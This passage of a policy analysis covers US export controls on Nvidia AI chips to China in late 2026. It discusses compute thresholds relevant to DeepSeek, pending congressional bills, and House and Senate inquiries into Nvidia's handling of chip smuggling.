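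The licence threshold is about 758 H200s or 214 B300s. A cluster of 758 H200s would need about a year to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training, and about three months for the smaller V4-Flash. The cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells that DeepSeek probably used for V4-Pro would be about ten times the limit if each chip had the B300's TPP. DeepSeek can therefore rent enough chips for experiments without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough to train its next large model in a reasonable time.

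It could try to split its work among unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. That would suit small experiments and some reinforcement learning, but not pre-training, where all the chips have to exchange results constantly. Data centres with links good enough for that would probably count as one under the rule.

The rule covers exporters who supply a data centre only if they know about the use, which under American export law includes being aware that it is highly likely. A customer registered in Singapore might hide a Chinese parent from them. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If DeepSeek rented Blackwells before November, it may now be less clear whether that was lawful. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

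A third kind of compromise relies on tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies renting out AI computing outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Tracking would help catch smugglers, but it would do less to police a licensed sale to DeepSeek, because someone could misuse a chip without moving it.

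### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers from both parties want to write tighter controls into law instead of leaving them to the administration. In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill for the 2027 financial year, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are part of the same effort. Faisal describes what all three bills would do.

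| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on an H200 sale to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote use of advanced chips abroad, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Congress could try to stop the licence |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | The seller would have to help show where the chips were |
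| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for those countries to align their own rules | None directly, but DeepSeek might need H200s for longer if Huawei's output grew more slowly |

As Faisal describes them, none of the bills bans the H200. The Blackwell ban would mostly preserve current BIS policy, but it would stop the president from changing that policy on his own, as Trump did with the H200 in December 2025. The 30-day review matters more for DeepSeek, because a licence for a company with its reputation would easily draw opposition in Congress. If Congress had to pass a resolution to block the sale, as it does with arms exports, the president could still veto it.

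People on either side of the argument could support the MATCH Act. Chinese chipmakers need foreign equipment, so restricting it would keep companies such as DeepSeek reliant on Nvidia for longer. Someone who favours H200 sales could support the act for that reason, while an opponent could support it because it would keep Chinese chips from replacing the H200s.

Warren backs all three bills and wants a tag on every exported chip. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing probably objected most to the limits on equipment, since it was already restricting H200 imports itself.

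On 3 December Scott signalled for the first time that he supported the chip bills, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills to the defence package. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face a complete ban.

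As of 5 December, the three bills were not yet law because Congress still had to pass the final defence package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text. But Congress dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. At a hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and was now claiming to support it.

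### The inquiry into Nvidia

Congress is also investigating whether Nvidia did enough to keep its chips away from restricted Chinese buyers. Huang is answering those questions as chief executive again. Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director, a little over a week after he resigned. The board said it had consulted senior government officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump agreed but said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

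The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Many questions concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Commerce Department had moved to blacklist the week before. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped the sales. He did not deny that smuggling happened, though in 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

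He was clearer in public two days later, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he maintained the company itself had complied with the controls. Both statements could be true, because Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, and a chip can change hands several times before anyone smuggles it. But a seller's assurance about a Chinese buyer becomes less reliable as smuggling becomes more common.

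In an interview on 2 December, Teter said that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales to China around early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. He then combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several government departments.

The committee says Chinese military companies helped write American security conditions. That goes further than its own summary, which does not say whether officials accepted any of the edits. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of such companies only in June. BIS had a legitimate reason to ask whether buyers could accept its terms, since a licence with unworkable conditions produces no sales. Having Nvidia speak for the buyers is much harder to defend, because the rule depends on Nvidia to check them.

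Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix, the two suspected fronts, to handle H200 sales. This makes Nvidia's "low" rating of the diversion risk in those applications look worse, because a customer that insists on an unfamiliar middleman is a standard warning sign in export control.

He said he had blocked Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. Since November 2026 Nvidia has also blocked companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive, but it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in South-East Asia. If it didn't, those companies could still have bought its chips from someone else.

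The committee's summaries of the two interviews are relevant to any sale to DeepSeek, though they don't mention the company. The seller would have to find out who was really buying the chips and where they would go, and the inquiry has found weaknesses in how Nvidia checks both.

On 4 December the two House committees published the transcript of Huang's interview. The chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, accused him of "willful blindness" and called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee said Huang himself agreed that strong licensing rules and action against smuggling were needed.

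The Senate Banking Committee wants to hear next from Lutnick, whose department issued the licences. It has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
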